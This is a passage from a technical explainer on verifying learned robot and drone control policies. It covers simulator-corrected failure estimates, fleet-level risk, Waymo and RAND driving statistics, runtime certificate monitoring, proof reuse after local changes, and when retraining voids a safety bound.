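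Real trials can also correct a simulator's average error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. The team draws many situations from the operating conditions and simulates all of them. It then picks some of them at random and also runs those on the real robot. If $f_i$ is the simulated result in situation $i$ and $Y_i$ the real one, with 1 for a failure, the estimate from $M$ simulated trials and $n$ real ones is

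$$\hat p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

The second term is the correction. For example, a robot fails in 10% of 1,000 simulated trials. In the situations from 50 of those trials, the real robot fails seven times and the simulated one four times. The correction is $14\% - 8\% = 6$ percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 16%.

A confidence interval must account for the uncertainty in both terms. Badithela and colleagues calculate the interval with a betting method related to the running score for test flights. It is valid for any number of trials and requires only that the scores have known limits.

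The correction saves real trials only if $Y_i - f_i$ varies less than $Y_i$ does. When real and simulated scores have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, this means

$$2(1-\rho) < 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho > 0.5.$$

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a robot arm that had to pick up toy kitchen items and other objects. They trained the first, a diffusion policy, which generates movements by refining random noise, on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate. The second was π0, a large pretrained robot model, which they fine-tuned on seven objects. Both policies learned by imitation, but SureSim uses only their scores, so it works equally well for policies from reinforcement learning.

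| Policy and start positions | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | more than 25% |
| π0, four start positions | 0.59 | more than 20% |
| π0, three easier start positions | −0.05 | none |

For the diffusion policy, 60 real objects and 700 additional simulated ones gave a 90% interval 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. More simulation would have narrowed the interval very little, since the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs. In the last row, π0 did well with most objects, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained.

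The theorem behind these savings also requires the paired and additional situations to follow the same distribution. The 120 real objects represented that distribution. The additional simulated objects came from an existing collection, filtered to remove those with no real counterpart. It is plausible, but unproven, that they follow the same distribution as the real objects.

SureSim does not reduce the number of real landings needed to verify the drone's target of at most 1 failure in 1,000. A real landing might fail where the simulated one succeeds, perhaps because of a fault that the simulator lacks. To show with 95% confidence that this happens in at most 1 landing in 1,000, the team needs about 2,995 paired landings without such a case, as many as the ordinary test requires. The method helps when failures are common enough to appear in a few dozen trials.

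### From one landing to a fleet

A failure rate that sounds small for one landing can make failure likely over a week. If a policy fails once in 1,000 landings and the landings are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 landings is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

The fleet of forty drones that each land ten times a day reaches 1,000 landings in two and a half days. The chance of at least one failure over that period is 5% if the failure rate is about 1 in 19,500 landings.

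When landings share a cause of failure, such as a storm, several drones may crash in one afternoon and then none for months. The expected number of failures is the same as if the landings were independent, but the clustering matters to an operator who has to pay for the failures or keep a service running. The chance of at least one failure in $N$ landings is at most $Np$, however the landings depend on one another.

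The 5% chance that the bound is wrong doesn't average out across the fleet, because all forty drones run the same network. If the tests happened to produce so few failures that the bound is too low, it is too low for every drone.

### What operating data can show

Once the fleet is flying, its landings are the best evidence about its failure rate because they happen under actual operating conditions. After 30 days, the fleet has made 12,000 landings. If four failed, the 95% upper bound falls to about 0.076%, tighter than the original claim. If 25 failed, the same method gives a lower bound of 0.145%, so the drone misses its target under current conditions, regardless of the test campaign's results.

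For driving, the first well-known calculation of this kind was discouraging. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Showing a rate no higher than this with 95% confidence takes

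$$\frac{\ln 20}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before release. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves at the time.

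Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It drove almost 51 million of those in the last three months, about nine times the pace of the test fleet in the RAND report. It had 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The published rates for crashes with a serious injury or a death work out to three such crashes in total. The table applies the exact method for counts to each city.

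| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Overall, the bound is about a seventh of the human rate. In Atlanta, the rate could still be higher than the human one, despite a perfect record over 8.6 million miles. The count of three could also rise, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report.

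The total mileage almost equals the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but that figure applies only to a record without deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The practical obstacle also remains, because Waymo collected these miles after release, with passengers on board.

The record covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. The human benchmarks exclude freeways. Waymo notes that its cities have no significant snowfall, so the figures don't show how the cars would perform in a snowy one. It also notes that the comparison does not fully account for the time of day. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, covers about 50 million driverless miles and counts crashes of all severities. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall, but only 35% lower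 in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

This is also not the failure rate of one frozen policy. A driverless car combines different kinds of learned networks with conventional software, and the company updated that software during the years it was accumulating these miles. The figures are strong evidence about the service as its operator ran it, but they do not bound the failure rate of the next version.

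An operator who checks the count every day faces the same problem as a team that stops testing when the count looks good. The running score solves the problem here too, with an alarm that sounds when the score reaches 20. The score starts at 1, and each failure multiplies it by 3 and each clean landing by $0.997/0.999$. If the true failure rate is at most 0.001, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is at most 5%, however long the operator watches. If the rate has risen to 0.003, the alarm sounds after roughly a week of the fleet's landings.

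### Checking a certificate while the system runs

If the bound comes from a certificate function, the operator can check for changed conditions during normal flight instead of waiting for crashes. The check is whether the function's value still falls on average, or rises no faster than the proof allows. A single rise does not show that this assumption has failed, because gusts cause occasional rises even when it holds.

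Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, a paper from October, therefore let a program bet against the certificate. It starts with a wealth of 1. After each step it calculates a score $W$, which is positive if the certificate's value rose by more than allowed, and multiplies its wealth by

$$1 + \lambda W.$$

The stake $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and the program must choose it before seeing the step. While the assumption holds, the average score is zero or less, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. The program raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. As with the running score, the chance that this ever happens while the assumption holds is at most 5%.

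One of their examples is a robot that climbs toward a target and slips back in a quarter of its steps. A slip scores 0.75 and a forward step −0.25. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the average factor is 1 at the expected slip rate. If the ground becomes slippery and the robot slips in 40% of steps, the wealth reaches 20 after about 65 steps.

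Real violations may occur in only part of the state space, and a simple average of all past scores dilutes them. Giacobbe and colleagues compared a program that weights all past scores equally with one that gives more weight to scores from nearby states. They simulated 50 runs in each setting.

| Change to the system | Alarms, equal weights | Alarms, nearby states | Median delay in steps, nearby states |
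|---|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% of its heating | 0 | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building loses 12% of its heating | 0 | 50 | 732 |
| Tank bursts with probability 0.45 | 0 | 34 | 28,507 |
| Controller 5% weaker | 19 | 16 | – |
| Controller 20% weaker | 50 | 50 | 2,264 |

With a controller only 5% weaker, the assumption failed at every step, but the program detected the failure in fewer than half of the runs. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a certificate still holds. If the program carries its wealth from one landing to the next, a detection delay of 732 steps spans fewer than four drone landings, while a delay of 28,507 steps spans about 143.

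An alarm means that the proof no longer supports the bound, though the failure rate may still be low. The operator also needs sensors that measure every variable in the certificate, and a known limit on how far the certificate's value can drop in one step. If that limit is wrong, the monitor can lose its guarantee on false alarms.

### Reusing a proof after a local change

Rechecking a certificate from scratch can take minutes or hours of computing. If the change affects only a known part of the state space, much of the old proof remains valid. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025) show how much in *VeRecycle*, without assuming anything about what happens inside the changed region.

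Let $V$ be the old certificate, $\varepsilon$ its failure bound, and $m$ the lowest value of $V$ anywhere in the changed region. The new bound is

$$\varepsilon' = \max\left(\varepsilon, \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

The system behaves exactly as before until it enters the region. It can enter only by reaching a state where $V$ is at least $m$, which by Ville's inequality happens with probability at most $1/m$. The formula counts every entry as a failure.

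In the walk toward danger, the draught at position 3 raised the true failure rate to about 1 in 729, above the bound from the certificate $8^x$. At that position $V = 8^3 = 512$, so the new bound is 1 in 512, which is valid and needed no new proof. A draught at position 1 would give a bound of only 1 in 8. If $m$ is 1 or less, as it is when the change reaches the start states, the bound is useless.

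Lutz and colleagues applied the formula to a simulated warehouse robot that used PPO-trained policies to move between nine rooms. In one example, the certificate for moving between two rooms guaranteed an 88% probability of success. After an unknown change in another room, the guarantee fell to 70%. Across their experiments, applying the formula took about a thousandth as much computation as a complete new certification.

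The robot crosses the warehouse by running several policies in sequence, so it can also choose a route that avoids the changed room. Averaged over seven possible locations of the change, the best route still had a guaranteed success probability of 38%. Refining the old certificates raised this to 42%, while training new ones from scratch reached 20%. None of these figures would meet the drone's target, but how much of the guarantee the method can recover depends on the original certificate, and less is lost when that certificate is tighter.

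The hard part is determining which states a change affects. A new mast beside the landing pad affects a limited set of positions, but a heavier payload alters every movement of the drone, so the changed region includes the start states and the old proof no longer applies.

### When the policy changes

Retraining voids the bound, even if it is only a few extra hours to fix one defect, because the old test campaign contains no landings by the new network. A drone that keeps learning in service has no fixed $p$, so its operator has to either freeze the network and test it or rely on a guarantee for the learning process itself.

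There is one narrow exception, for changes that should leave behaviour intact, such as storing the weights at lower precision. Suppose that the policy always picks one action from a finite list. The engineers feed the recorded observations from the old test landings to the new network and compare its choices with those the old network made. As long as both choose the same actions, they would fly the same landing. The new network can therefore fail only in landings where the old one fails or where the two disagree at least once:

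$$p_{\text{new}} \le \Pr(\text{old network fails, or the two disagree}).$$

If neither happens in any of 2,995 recorded landings, the new network meets the target with 95% confidence, without any new flights. This holds only if the engineers did not use those recordings to create or select the new network. The condition is strict, because the networks must agree on all 599,000 decisions and even a disagreement that looks harmless counts as a failure.

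Frequent releases require a smaller $\delta$ for each test. If a team tests twelve versions a year and allows a 5% chance of error each time, the chance of accepting at least one bad version can reach 46%. Dividing the 5% among the twelve tests keeps that chance to at most 5%, but raises the number of clean landings needed in each campaign from 2,995 to 5,478. A team can reduce the total amount of testing by releasing fewer, larger updates.

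### Warning signs and responses

An operator can write down in advance which observations would suspend the claimed bound. After a crash, people will feel pressure to explain the event away, and a written rule makes that harder.

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Weather, payload or site outside the stated operating conditions | Stop relying on the bound there and test those conditions separately before flying in them routinely |
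| More landings in difficult conditions that the tests did cover | Recalculate the average from the separate bound for each range |
| Real landings fail where paired simulations succeed | Withdraw any claim that rests on the simulator alone and look for the missing fault |
| Running score for failures reaches its limit | Withdraw the claim, restrict or ground the fleet, and investigate before any new test campaign |
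| Failures cluster by day, drone or battery | Look for a shared cause and count days or drones instead of landings |
| Certificate monitor raises an alarm | Switch to a bound that does not use the certificate, find where the model is wrong, and reuse the proof only if the change is local |
| Landings missing from the logs | Count them as failures until someone has established what happened |
| Checksum of the weights, control rate or sensor software differs from the tested version | Restore the tested version or run a new campaign |
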